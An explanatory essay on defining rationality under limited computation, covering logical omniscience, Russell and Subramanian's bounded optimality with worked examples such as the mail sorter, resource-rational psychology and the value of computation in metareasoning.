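# Defining rational and optimal behavior relative to a computational budget

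## Why does rationality need redefining when computation is limited?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between actions when it is uncertain what each will lead to. An agent can be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. The standard theory ranks actions by their expected results and ignores the work of comparing them. Real agents have limited time and memory, and finding the best action often takes far more than they have. An agent's computational budget is the limit on its computation, or the penalty it incurs for computing. Since the 1950s, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed definitions of rational behavior relative to such a budget. This field is often called bounded rationality.

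### Perfect rationality and logical omniscience

The standard theory describes an agent by its wants and its beliefs. A utility function U gives each outcome s a number, which is higher the more the agent wants that outcome. A probability P(s | a) expresses how likely the agent thinks outcome s is if it takes action a. The expected utility of the action is then the average

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × U(s)

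over all possible outcomes. Perfect rationality means always choosing an action with the highest expected utility, whatever it costs to find.

The probabilities are the agent's own, so a perfectly rational agent can be ignorant of much about the world, but it cannot be slow. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian pointed out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that selecting an action takes computation and computation takes time, so perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. A weaker standard, which they call calculative rationality, lets the agent deliver the right answer late. Their example is a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long.

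A coherent agent must also know every consequence of what it knows, a property philosophers call logical omniscience. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that is certain of 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of the digit as well, and the same reasoning applies to every theorem. The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950.

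The theory does not allow for logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that an agent has not had time to work out from what it already knows. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast it with uncertainty about the physical world. Suppose someone knows which program a computer is running but not what it will output. Thinking will not help if the input depends on a coin toss that the person did not see, but it is enough if the program calculates whether a certain digit of π is even.

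In the 1960s, the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested a weaker rule, under which the constraint on A and B applies only once the agent has established that A implies B. This removes the absurd demand, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that it leaves open what probabilities the agent should assign before it finds the proof, which is when it needs them.

### A bet on a digit of π

*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 1967) opens with the statistician Leonard Savage's complaint that a person who must bet on a remote digit of π has to compute it to comply with the theory of personal probability, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

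*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between two options. One pays 1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 1, and nothing if it is 0. The other pays 0.6 for certain. A logically omniscient agent assigns a probability of either 0 or 1 to the digit being 1, so the first option is worth either nothing or 1 to it. A theory that assumes logical omniscience therefore yields only the advice to compute the digit and then choose. No known method computes it in much fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ steps. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 10⁸² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

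Most people would take the 0.6, because they would treat the digit like a coin toss and value the first option at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues share this intuition, provided that nobody with a realistic budget can predict such digits better than chance. The example also lets us quantify Savage's point about waste. For people who reason this way, learning the digit would raise the expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.8, since half the time they would collect 1 and half the time they would fall back on 0.6. Learning the digit is therefore worth 0.2, and any computation that costs more is a loss. The classical theory doesn't support this reasoning, because it doesn't allow a mathematical fact to have a probability of 0.5.

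Some philosophers keep logical omniscience as an ideal and treat every real agent as falling short of it. This position is consistent, but it does little to distinguish better agents from worse ones. Suppose one person takes the 0.6, while another is sure for no reason that the digit is 1 and takes the first option. If the digit happens to be 1, the second person's choice is the one that matches the ideal.

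The Dutch book argument, a classical argument for coherence, holds that an agent with incoherent probabilities will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. An agent that gives the remote digit a probability of 0.5 is open to this loss in principle, because a bookmaker who knows the digit can always take the winning side. But the bookmaker has to compute the digit first, and a bookmaker with the same budget as the agent does not know which side to take. Whether 0.5 is a foolish price therefore depends on whether the bookmaker can compute the digit.

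### Programs, running time and efficiency

A program is a finite list of instructions for a machine. Its running time is the number of elementary steps it takes before it stops, which usually grows with n, the number of symbols needed to write the input down. Computer scientists usually call a program efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, so a program with an exponential running time, such as 2ⁿ, is not considered efficient.

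The bet on π shows how large the difference is. The number 10¹⁰⁰ has 333 binary digits, so a request for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is an input of size 333. A program that took n³ steps on an input of size n would need about 37 million steps, a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer, while a program that computes all the earlier digits needs about 2³³² steps.

Efficiency in this sense is asymptotic, meaning that it concerns how the number of steps grows as inputs get larger and implies nothing about any particular input. For example, a program that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient but is useless even for inputs of size 10, while one that takes 2 to the power n/100 steps counts as inefficient but handles an input of size 1,000 in about a thousand steps. A concrete limit, such as ten hours on a particular computer, avoids this problem but creates another. If one program just prints 0 and another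 just prints 1, one of them gives the right answer about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit in a single step. The best program for the bet therefore fits within any budget, but nobody can tell which of the two it is without computing the digit.

This is partly why a theory of rationality under a budget cannot prescribe how to solve individual problems. Oesterheld and colleagues state that no theory can specify how an agent should best spend a given amount of computation on an arbitrary problem. They settle for an agent that faces a long series of problems and learns to do well in the limit. Such an agent ends up treating remote digits of π as even bets if it cannot predict them.

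*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) suggests that the difficulty with π may also arise in ordinary decisions. In Liu's model, the possible states of the world, the actions and the utilities are all fixed and few. The agent sees a signal, such as a company's accounts or the result of a drug trial, and has a full description of the process that produced it, so it only has to work out what the signal implies and act on it. Liu proved that an efficient program can always pick the action with the highest expected utility only if some action is best in every state, in which case the agent can ignore the signal. The proof relies on the unproved assumption that no efficient algorithm can decide whether more than half of the possible inputs to a logical circuit make it output 1. Liu constructs a signal for which one action is best if the answer is yes and another if it is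 no, so any program that always chose correctly would also solve the circuit problem.

Settling for slightly less than the best payoff does not help much. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and the action matching the state pays 2 while the other pays 1. An agent that always takes the same action is sure of at least half of the best achievable payoff. By Liu's second theorem, no efficient deterministic program can guarantee 51% of it after every possible signal, assuming that P ≠ NP, the best-known hardness assumption in computer science. These are worst-case results about programs that must handle every signal-generating process, and many real processes are surely easier. Liu also found that an agent that can tolerate occasional failures can get as close to the best payoff as it likes by simulating the process many times and learning from the samples, provided the number of possible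 signals is not too large.

### When the environment contains other agents

Game theory covers cases in which an agent's result also depends on the choices of others. A strategy is a player's complete plan, which may include random choices. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest.

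In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match and pays 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players show each side half the time. If a player shows heads 60% of the time, the opponent's best response wins 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round on average. The strategy's exploitability is this amount, the most an opponent can win from it per round on average.

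How much a strategy can be exploited also depends on how much the opponent can compute. Suppose a player has spent a year computing binary digits far into π, and now shows heads for every 1 and tails for every 0. An opponent who knows the plan and has unlimited computation can predict every move and win 1 per round, but an opponent with only one minute per move cannot predict the digits and breaks even.

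Logical omniscience causes contradictions once the world includes predictions of the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an offer with two options, one of which pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this offer, picks the certain 1/2, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent knows what its program will pick. If it picks the certain option, then the other is worth 1 and it should have picked that. If it picks the other option, that option is worth 0 and it should have taken the 1/2. So no deterministic agent can be logically omniscient and choose optimally here. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that the example is artificial, but players in ordinary games also reason about each other's reasoning.

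Limits on computation can also change which outcomes are stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. If they play a fixed number of rounds, players with unlimited computation defect throughout, because they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1985 theorem by Abraham Neyman about players with limited memory. If each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an equilibrium with almost complete cooperation exists.

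### What a definition has to specify

A definition of rationality relative to a computational budget must specify whose computation is limited, what form the limit takes, and what standard the agent must meet.

Computational limits can apply to the agent, its critics, or a judge. The agent is the obvious choice. Russell and Subramanian define an agent as boundedly optimal if it runs the program that does best among all those its machine can run. Garrabrant and colleagues instead limit the critics, requiring that no polynomial-time betting strategy can make unlimited profits from the agent's probabilities. Their own reasoner uses far more computation than its critics, and they call it impractical. One can also limit a judge, for example by counting a sequence as random if no efficient test can tell it from coin tosses. A guarantee against limited critics or judges can fail against a stronger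 one. For example, a player who uses the digits of π as if they were random can lose to an opponent who recognizes them.

A limit on computation can be a hard cap, such as the number of states in Neyman's machines. It can also be a penalty on deliberation, as in Good's 1971 proposal that agents should maximize expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". But working out how much deliberation is worthwhile is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem. A third kind of limit is a growth rate, such as polynomial time. Growth rates allow clean theorems, but these usually guarantee nothing about what the agent will do by any given date.

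Perfect rationality measures an agent against the best conceivable action. The alternatives measure it against a comparison class, which is a set of rival programs, bettors, tests or deviations. Oesterheld and colleagues leave the class open, mentioning as possibilities all computable strategies, all three-layer neural networks and all programs of 8 megabytes. A larger class gives a stronger guarantee, but the agent generally needs more computation.

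### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon began this line of work in 1955 with *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, which proposed treating limits on computation as part of the definition of rational choice, just as an animal's running speed limits what it can choose to do. His main example is a person selling a house who receives offers one at a time. Each day has an optimal acceptance price, which equals the expected sale price if the owner holds out and sets all later prices optimally. Calculating it requires the probability distribution of offers on every future day. Simon's seller does not have this information, so he starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts his price until he accepts one.

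Simon later named this procedure satisficing. The agent searches until it finds an option that meets its aspiration level, then takes that option and stops. The level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. Satisficing can greatly reduce the amount of search. Simon estimated that a typical middle-game chess position has about 10²⁴ possible continuations over the next sixteen moves, eight by each side. In the two positions he tried, looking only for a clearly good line meant examining fewer than 100.

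Other economists kept maximization but included the cost of search, so that the agent searches until the expected gain from one more look equals its cost. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) granted that the two approaches might coincide in the long run, but objected that the agent would have to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation already too complicated for it.

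This is a good objection, but satisficing lacks an adequate standard for judging agents. The agent has to meet only its own aspiration level, and a program that barely meets it counts as much as one that does far better with the same effort. Simon wrote in 1955 that the shortcuts people use may not be the best available even at their level of complexity. Russell and Subramanian conclude that his work was useful for describing real decision makers but produced no general account of how a limited agent ought to be built. For certain problems, one could calculate the best aspiration level with the rest of the agent's design held fixed.

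## What is the best program for a given machine?

Russell and Subramanian let the agent's whole design vary, not only its aspiration level. Their standard, bounded optimality, ranks the programs a machine can run by how well they do on average in the situations the designer expects. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz had already used the term in 1987, in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, where he listed it among the desirable properties of reasoning with limited resources. Russell and Subramanian formally defined it and constructed some simple agents that provably meet the standard.

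### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four standards by what each requires to be optimal. Perfect and calculative rationality concern the agent's actions. Metalevel rationality, their interpretation of Good's proposal to account for the resources used in deliberation, also covers the thinking that leads to each action. Bounded optimality concerns the program that produces all the agent's thinking and actions.

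| Standard | What must be optimal | A chess program that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Each action, at the moment it is due | Always makes the move with the highest expected score, in time |
| Calculative rationality | Each action, however late | Finds that move, perhaps long after losing on time |
| Metalevel rationality | The deliberation before each action | Carries out whichever analysis yields the best move within the time limit |
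| Bounded optimality | The program | Scores at least as well over its games as any other program the computer can run |

The difficulty with metalevel rationality is that deciding how to deliberate also takes time. Bounded optimality avoids this difficulty because a program's score already reflects all the machine time it uses, including any time spent reasoning about its own reasoning.

A bounded-optimal program can still make bad decisions. A chess program might blunder in a rare position because the checks needed to avoid the blunder would lose more games on time than they saved. Russell and Subramanian compare their approach to rule utilitarianism, the ethical view that one should judge general rules of conduct instead of individual acts.

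### The formal definition

An agent function f specifies an action for every possible history of what the agent has perceived. It describes behavior only and leaves open how the agent produces it. A machine M can run a certain set of programs, written L(M). Running a program l on M produces an agent function, Agent(l, M), which includes any delays: while the program is still computing, the agent does nothing or continues its previous action. The feasible agent functions are those that some program can produce on the machine:

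Feasible(M) = { Agent(l, M) : l in L(M) }

The set of feasible functions is much smaller than the set of computable functions. A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, but it is feasible only if a program on this machine gives that output at the right time. Perfect chess, for example, is computable but not feasible in a timed game on an ordinary computer.

A utility function U assigns a number to each complete history of the environment. V(l, M, E) is the utility of the history that results when machine M runs program l in environment E. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, V is the average over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities. A perfectly rational agent has the function f that maximizes V over all agent functions, whether or not any program can produce it. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

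l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L(M).

The utility function belongs to the designer, and the program need not represent it or calculate any expected utilities.

Only finitely many programs can fit on a machine with finite memory, so at least one of them must be best. This makes bounded optimality attainable by definition, unlike perfect rationality. But a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian say they are not ready to name the best one for chess, and turn to a much smaller class of programs.

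### Three kinds of time pressure

In their simple model, an agent faces a series of separate decisions. Its program is a list of rules that the machine runs in order. Each rule takes t seconds and then recommends an action with expected quality q. When time runs out or the list ends, the agent follows the best rule it has completed. The optimal list depends on the kind of time pressure:

- **Fixed deadline.** The best program is a single rule, the one with the highest quality among those that finish in time.
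- **Fixed cost per second, c.** The best program is again a single rule, the one with the highest value of q − ct.
- **Random deadline.** The agent knows only the probability of each possible deadline, and a signal tells it when the deadline arrives. Here a sequence of rules can beat any single rule, because a quick rule provides an answer in case the deadline comes early.

Russell and Subramanian give an example with three rules, written as (quality, seconds): r1 = (0.2, 2), r2 = (0.5, 5) and r3 = (0.7, 7). With a fixed deadline of six seconds, r2 is best. With no deadline but a penalty of 0.05 per second, r3 is best, with a net value of 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35.

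Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. The agent can run r1 and then r2, which finish after 2 and 7 seconds. The deadline falls between those times with probability 0.5, and after both with probability 0.3, so the sequence is worth

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Running r3 alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because the agent has no answer if the deadline comes in the first seven seconds. Adding r3 to the end of the sequence does not change its value, since r3 would finish at 14 seconds. Running r2 alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as the sequence, so there can be more than one bounded-optimal program. They tie because starting with r1 gains 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds but loses 0.3 if it falls between 5 and 7. If r1 took one second instead of two, the sequence would be worth 0.30, more than any rule run alone.

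With many rules, trying every sequence takes too long. Russell and Subramanian prove that some optimal sequence always runs its rules in order of increasing quality, which still leaves 2ⁿ candidates for n rules. They search these with dynamic programming, a method that builds the solution to a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones. Let S(i, t) be the highest value of any sequence that ends with rule i at time t, and let P(t) be the probability that the deadline has arrived by then. If the previous rule was k, running rule i raises the quality of the agent's answer from q_k to q_i, but only if the deadline has not yet come. So

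S(i, t) = max over k < i of [ S(k, t − tᵢ) + (qᵢ − q_k)(1 − P(t)) ].

For 40 rules taking 1 to 40 seconds, the table takes about 1.3 million steps to fill, compared with about a trillion candidate sequences.

### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tested the method on a simulated mail sorter. The machine has to read each letter's address and send the letter to the right bin before the next one arrives. A correctly sorted letter scores 1 and a misdirected one scores 0. The machine can also send a letter to a reject bin, which is at least as good as misdirecting it. The real system that inspired the example used a single neural network on a chip.

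The simulation had 40 networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, and letters arrived at random intervals. Russell and Subramanian assumed that a network running for t seconds reads an address correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% after one second and 93% after three. They compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network and with two rules of thumb. One rule chose the network that would finish in time for 50% of letters, and the other chose the network that would finish in time for 90%.

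The best sequence of networks and the best single network both scored highest per second at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence scored about 7% higher on the same hardware. It rejected fewer letters because a fast network had usually supplied an answer before a slower one finished. In another test, letters arrived every 20 seconds on average. As the intervals between them became more irregular, the sequence's performance hardly changed and its advantage over the best single network grew.

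The 7% figure depends on the assumed accuracy curve, and the simulation assumes that the designer knows how good each network is and how often letters arrive. Russell and Subramanian relax part of this assumption. Suppose the designer learns the rules from examples, each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is within δ of the truth. The resulting program then falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most ε + 2δ. δ counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen sequence by δ and underrate a better one by as much. In practice both error bounds hold only with high probability, so the guarantee does too.

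### Asymptotic bounded optimality

A small change in a machine's speed can change which program is best on it. Computer scientists face a similar problem when they compare algorithms, and usually ignore differences of a constant factor in running time. Russell and Subramanian define asymptotic bounded optimality in the same spirit. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that

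V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀,

where kM is the same machine with k times the speed, or k times the memory. In other words, on a machine that is better by some fixed factor, the program's worst case is at least as good as any rival's on the original machine.

The best program still depends on the kind of time pressure, and a program designed for one pattern of deadlines may do badly under another. Russell and Subramanian show how to build a universal program that is asymptotically bounded-optimal for a whole family of patterns. It first runs the best program for a very short fixed deadline, then the best program for a deadline twice as long, and keeps doubling the deadline in this way.

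In the simple model, a machine four times faster is enough. Suppose a rival program on the original machine has to answer after t seconds. The deadlines in the universal program keep doubling, so one of them, D, is at least t and less than 2t. The original machine would run every program up to and including the one for D in less than D + D/2 + D/4 + … = 2D seconds, which is less than 4t. The faster machine therefore takes less than t seconds. By time t, the universal program has finished running the best program for a deadline at least as long as the rival's, so its answer is at least as good.

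For the three rules above, the universal program runs r1, then r1 again, then r3. On the fast machine it has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. With the deadline uniform over 0 to 10 seconds, it scores about 0.55, against 0.25 for the best program on the slow machine. The best program designed for the fast machine would score about 0.58, so much of the gain comes from the hardware, and not knowing the deadline pattern lowers the score only slightly in this example.

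The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. With random deadlines, it stops when the signal arrives. If utility falls by a fixed amount each second, it stops when it reaches a target quality, which Russell and Subramanian, following Simon, call an aspiration level. The definition puts no limit on k, so a program that needs a machine a million times faster could qualify. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded-optimal program unless k were enormous.

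### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists have applied bounded optimality to the human mind. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, replace the machine with a brain and the programs with the mental strategies, or heuristics, that the brain can carry out. The resource-rational heuristic for a kind of decision is the one that maximizes

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used.

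The cost is an opportunity cost, since time and attention spent on one decision are not available for others.

In a resource-rational analysis, a researcher describes the problem that a mental ability solves, assumes which operations the mind can perform and what resources they use, derives the best strategy, and tests its predictions against people's behavior. If the predictions fail, the researcher revises the assumptions and repeats the process, or stops if the assumptions are already realistic enough. Simon did not provide the standard of bounded optimality himself, but his satisficing procedure meets it in some cases. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2011 result by Andrew Caplin and colleagues, who showed that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is bounded-optimal for certain problems in which acquiring information uses resources.

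AI safety researchers have also taken up the approach. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of aligning AI systems with people who have limited cognitive abilities and possibly inconsistent preferences.

### Is the best program too hard to find?

In *Striking a Blow for Sanity in Theories of Rationality* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that adding constraints to an optimization problem usually makes it harder. He imagines engineers designing a robot to catch a ball. One team wants the robot to calculate the ball's path from its speed, its angle, the wind and the spin. Some members point out that the ball will land before the robot has finished, so they derive a formula that allows for the limits on what the robot can measure. The new formula is more complicated, so the robot would stand still even longer.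 Gigerenzer quotes the economist Thomas Sargent, who remarked that economists "must be smarter" to model less rational people.

This is a strong objection to an agent that solves the constrained problem each time it acts, but a bounded-optimal agent doesn't have to. The designer of the mail sorter works out the sequence once, and the machine then runs its networks in that fixed order. Likewise, if a robot with a simple rule of thumb catches more balls than one that calculates, the simple robot is better under the definition. Lieder and Griffiths make the same reply about people, suggesting that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good heuristics for most decisions, so people only have to use them.

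But something still has to find the heuristics. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue that this reply only moves the difficulty from the mind to evolution. They formalized the problem that evolution would have to solve and proved that it is intractable too. They obtained the same result for Gigerenzer's theory, in which the mind has an "adaptive toolbox" of simple heuristics suited to its environment. A mind that maximizes expected utility in the classical way is tractable to evolve, but its calculations would be intractable. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* reports that evolving the toolbox remains intractable even if the toolbox and the environment developed together.

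These theorems rule out an efficient process that solves every case of the adaptation problem, but not one that often finds good heuristics. Lieder and Griffiths claim little more than that such a process exists. They write that we should not expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational, because the processes of adaptation are themselves limited. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues also conclude in *The roots of rationality* that bounded optimality can only be an approximation. An agent that thinks about how much to think could do so forever, so part of its decision process has to be fixed. The paper suggests that slower processes such as learning and evolution may supply that part.

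Automated machine learning tools search for a good learning algorithm and settings for a given data set, usually within a time limit. In *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021), Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues treat such a tool as an agent with limited resources. They doubt that existing tools make provably optimal use of those resources.

I think the intractability objection therefore rules out any general guarantee that designers or evolution will find the best program, but designers can still use bounded optimality to compare programs. They can run two candidates on a sample of the expected situations and keep the better one.

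### Which machine and which environments?

A program is bounded-optimal only relative to a machine and a set of environments. Russell and Subramanian intend this dependence, since a designer always has a particular machine. Asymptotic optimality removes part of the dependence on the machine's speed. They also speculate that good designs will be fairly stable across machines that are neither very weak nor powerful enough to compute perfectly rational decisions.

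The dependence on environments is harder to remove. Bhui and colleagues explain that, by the "no free lunch" theorems, no algorithm is best in every setting, because any assumption an algorithm relies on is misleading in some environment. Whoever defines the best program therefore has to specify which environments matter and how much.

A narrow choice of environments can make the standard useless. If the only environment is the earlier bet on the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, and the digit happens to be 1, a program that gambles for no reason counts as bounded-optimal. The definition gives a more sensible answer if the bet can be on any digit between the 10¹⁰⁰th and the 10¹⁰¹th. No machine could store more than a tiny fraction of those digits, so if there is no shortcut for predicting them, the best program takes the certain 0.6 almost every time.

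Even then, V depends on mathematical facts that the designer may not know. Bounded optimality limits the agent's computation but not that of whoever ranks the programs, so it does not explain how a designer should handle logical uncertainty.

Lieder and Griffiths handle uncertainty about the environment by averaging a heuristic's performance over all the environments consistent with the available information. They propose treating uncertainty about people's mental capacities the same way. A memory strategy designed for someone who can hold seven items in mind might be disastrous for someone who can hold only four.

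### Can any behavior be called optimal?

If the theorist can choose the machine, the environments and the utility function, bounded optimality rules out almost no program, because any program is optimal for a machine that can run only that program. Engineers need not worry much about this, since they usually know their hardware and what they want it to do. It is a serious problem for psychologists, who have to infer the mind's limits and goals partly from the behavior they want to explain.

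Gigerenzer argued that each new constraint in any constrained optimization model gives the theorist another number to adjust, and that a model with enough of these can fit almost any data, even data generated by two contradictory theories. In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complained that researchers assume limits on time in one study, on memory in another and on attention in a third, which invites "just-so" stories. They would use the same kind of limit in every study, on how much information a mental process can transmit.

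Lieder and Griffiths reject treating all limits as one kind, because a shortage of time differs from a shortage of memory, and the mind can be limited in how much it computes as well as in how much it represents. They agree that researchers should measure the limits independently wherever possible. If researchers have to estimate a limit from behavior, the model should also predict behavior it was not designed to fit. They concede that researchers often have to rely on such estimates, which can make the models difficult to falsify in practice.

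Some resource-rational models have made wrong predictions. In one kind of experiment, people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and earn points for correct answers. Waiting longer improves each judgment but leaves time for fewer of them, so researchers can calculate the waiting policy that earns the most points per second. Lieder and Griffiths report that people wait too long by this standard. The data could contradict the model because the experimenters had set the rewards and derived the best policy from them.

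Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus pointed to everyday failures of human memory that the brain's limited capacity does not seem to explain. Lieder and Griffiths answered that human memory might be bounded-optimal for the environments in which people evolved rather than for the twenty-first century. This may be true, but without independent evidence about what people needed to remember in those environments, the same answer could excuse almost any failure.

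Lieder and Griffiths say they assume bounded optimality to generate hypotheses about how the mind works, not to prove people rational. They accept that even successful predictions would show only that the assumption is useful. But they also propose judging people by resource rationality, and redefining a cognitive bias as a departure from it. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, finds the method convincing but not the proposed standard. In their reply, Lieder and Griffiths base the standard on expected utility theory, so that a resource-rational mind is one that gets as much utility in the long run as its limits allow. They also recommend that anyone judging a person's rationality state which goals, limits and environments the judgment assumes.

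## How long should an agent think before it acts?

A bounded-optimal program makes the best use of its machine on average, but the definition doesn't specify how the program divides its time. People and programs often have to choose whether to keep thinking about a problem or act on what they have worked out so far. Computer scientists call making this choice metareasoning. Good used the term "type II rationality" to describe agents that do it perfectly.

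### The value of computation

An agent can treat a computation like any other action and ask what it is worth. The value of computation is the expected utility of the best action after the computation, minus the expected utility of the best action now, minus the cost of computing. If c is the computation and r is its result, then

VOC(c) = E[ maxₐ EU(a | r) ] − maxₐ EU(a) − cost(c),

where E averages over the results the agent considers possible.

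Suppose action A is worth 5, and action B is equally likely to be worth 8 or 0. B is worth 4 on average, so without further thought the agent takes A. One computation would reveal what B is worth. The agent would then get 8 from B half the time and 5 from A otherwise, for an average of 6.5, which is 1.5 more than it gets without computing. If running the computation reduces the payoff by 0.5, it is still worth doing, with a net gain of 1, but if it reduces the payoff by 2, the agent loses 0.5 on average.

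A computation has value only if its result could change the agent's choice. If A were worth 9, the agent would take A whatever it learned about B, so even a very quick computation would be a waste. The formula also requires probabilities for facts that the agent could work out, such as the equal chance that B is worth 8, so it assumes the agent already has a sensible way to handle logical uncertainty.

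*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to James Matheson, who in 1968 adapted an existing theory of how much a decision maker should pay for information. Good independently proposed using the idea to control a chess program's search in the same year. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz separated what a computation reveals about the problem from the burden it places on the user. In his example of a medical program that advises a physician, the burden includes the delay to treatment and the physician's difficulty in understanding the reasons for the recommendation.

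### Looking one step ahead

The formula assumes that the agent will act as soon as the computation ends. A myopic rule always makes this assumption. Under such a rule, the agent repeatedly performs the computation with the highest value and acts once no computation has a positive value. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) used this approach in a program that plays Othello. It soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions the same way. But Russell and Wefald also showed that the assumption does not hold in general.

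The myopic rule can stop too early because it may take more than one computation to change the agent's choice. Suppose A is still worth 5, but B is worth 9 if two independent facts are both true and 0 otherwise. Each fact has a 50% chance of being true, and checking it lowers the agent's utility by 0.3. If the agent checks one fact and finds it true, B is worth 4.5 on average, which is still less than A. A single check can never change the choice, so an agent following the myopic rule takes A at once. A better plan is to check one fact and, if it is true, check the other. The agent then finds that B is worth 9 a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 1, while the checks lower its utility by an average of 0.45.

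The value of a computation should therefore account for the computations that may follow it. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses a definition of this kind, which assumes that the agent performs the computation and then continues in the best possible way, and subtracts a penalty for every computation in the sequence. By this definition, the first check is worth 0.55, compared with −0.3 under the myopic rule.

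Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic rule continues computing, the best policy does too, so the myopic rule can stop too early but never too late. They also proved that if each computation reduces the agent's utility by c, the best policy performs on average no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by c. Perfect information in the first example is worth 1.5, so the limit is 15 when c is 0.1.

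This limit applies only to the average. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, and another succeeds with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, both equally likely. The agent can pay a small fee to simulate the uncertain action. Hay and colleagues show that, for a suitable fee, the best policy is to keep simulating until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. Whenever the numbers are equal, there is a 4/9 chance that they will be equal again after two more simulations, so the agent could exceed any given number of simulations. By then it may have paid more than the decision was worth, but continuing is still the right choice because stopping would not recover the money.

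What the agent should think about also depends on its other options. In another example from Hay and colleagues, action X is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and action Y is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability. Finding out either action's value subtracts 0.2 from the agent's utility. If the agent also has a safe action worth 0, it should investigate X first. If the safe action is worth 1, it should investigate Y first, because it can take the safe action instead if Y turns out to be worth only 0.25.

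One proposal, the "blinkered" policy, aims to avoid both extreme short-sightedness and the heavy computation of full planning by considering any number of further computations, but only about one action at a time. In simulations with 25 actions, it did better than the myopic rule and several established methods. In a program that plays Go on a small board, a related rule stopped simulating games when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, the program won 64% of its games against a standard version of itself.

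### Deciding how to decide

Deciding how long to think also takes computation. Hay and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which an agent compares one uncertain action with a known alternative and each simulation reduces its utility by c. They proved that the best policy uses at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations and that calculating this policy takes time proportional to 1/c². If c is 0.001, the agent will run at most 247 simulations, but calculating the policy takes on the order of a million steps. The calculation is worthwhile only if each step reduces utility by far less than a simulation does.

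The agent could first consider whether the planning is worthwhile, but that would also take time, so it could consider whether that is worthwhile, and so on without end. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) illustrates this regress with a choice between a sure $100 and a bet that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. Someone who cannot tell whether the number is prime could try to compute the answer, but may not know how hard that would be or whether a calculator could do it. They could buy a book of algorithms to help choose a method, but they may be unsure about the book too.

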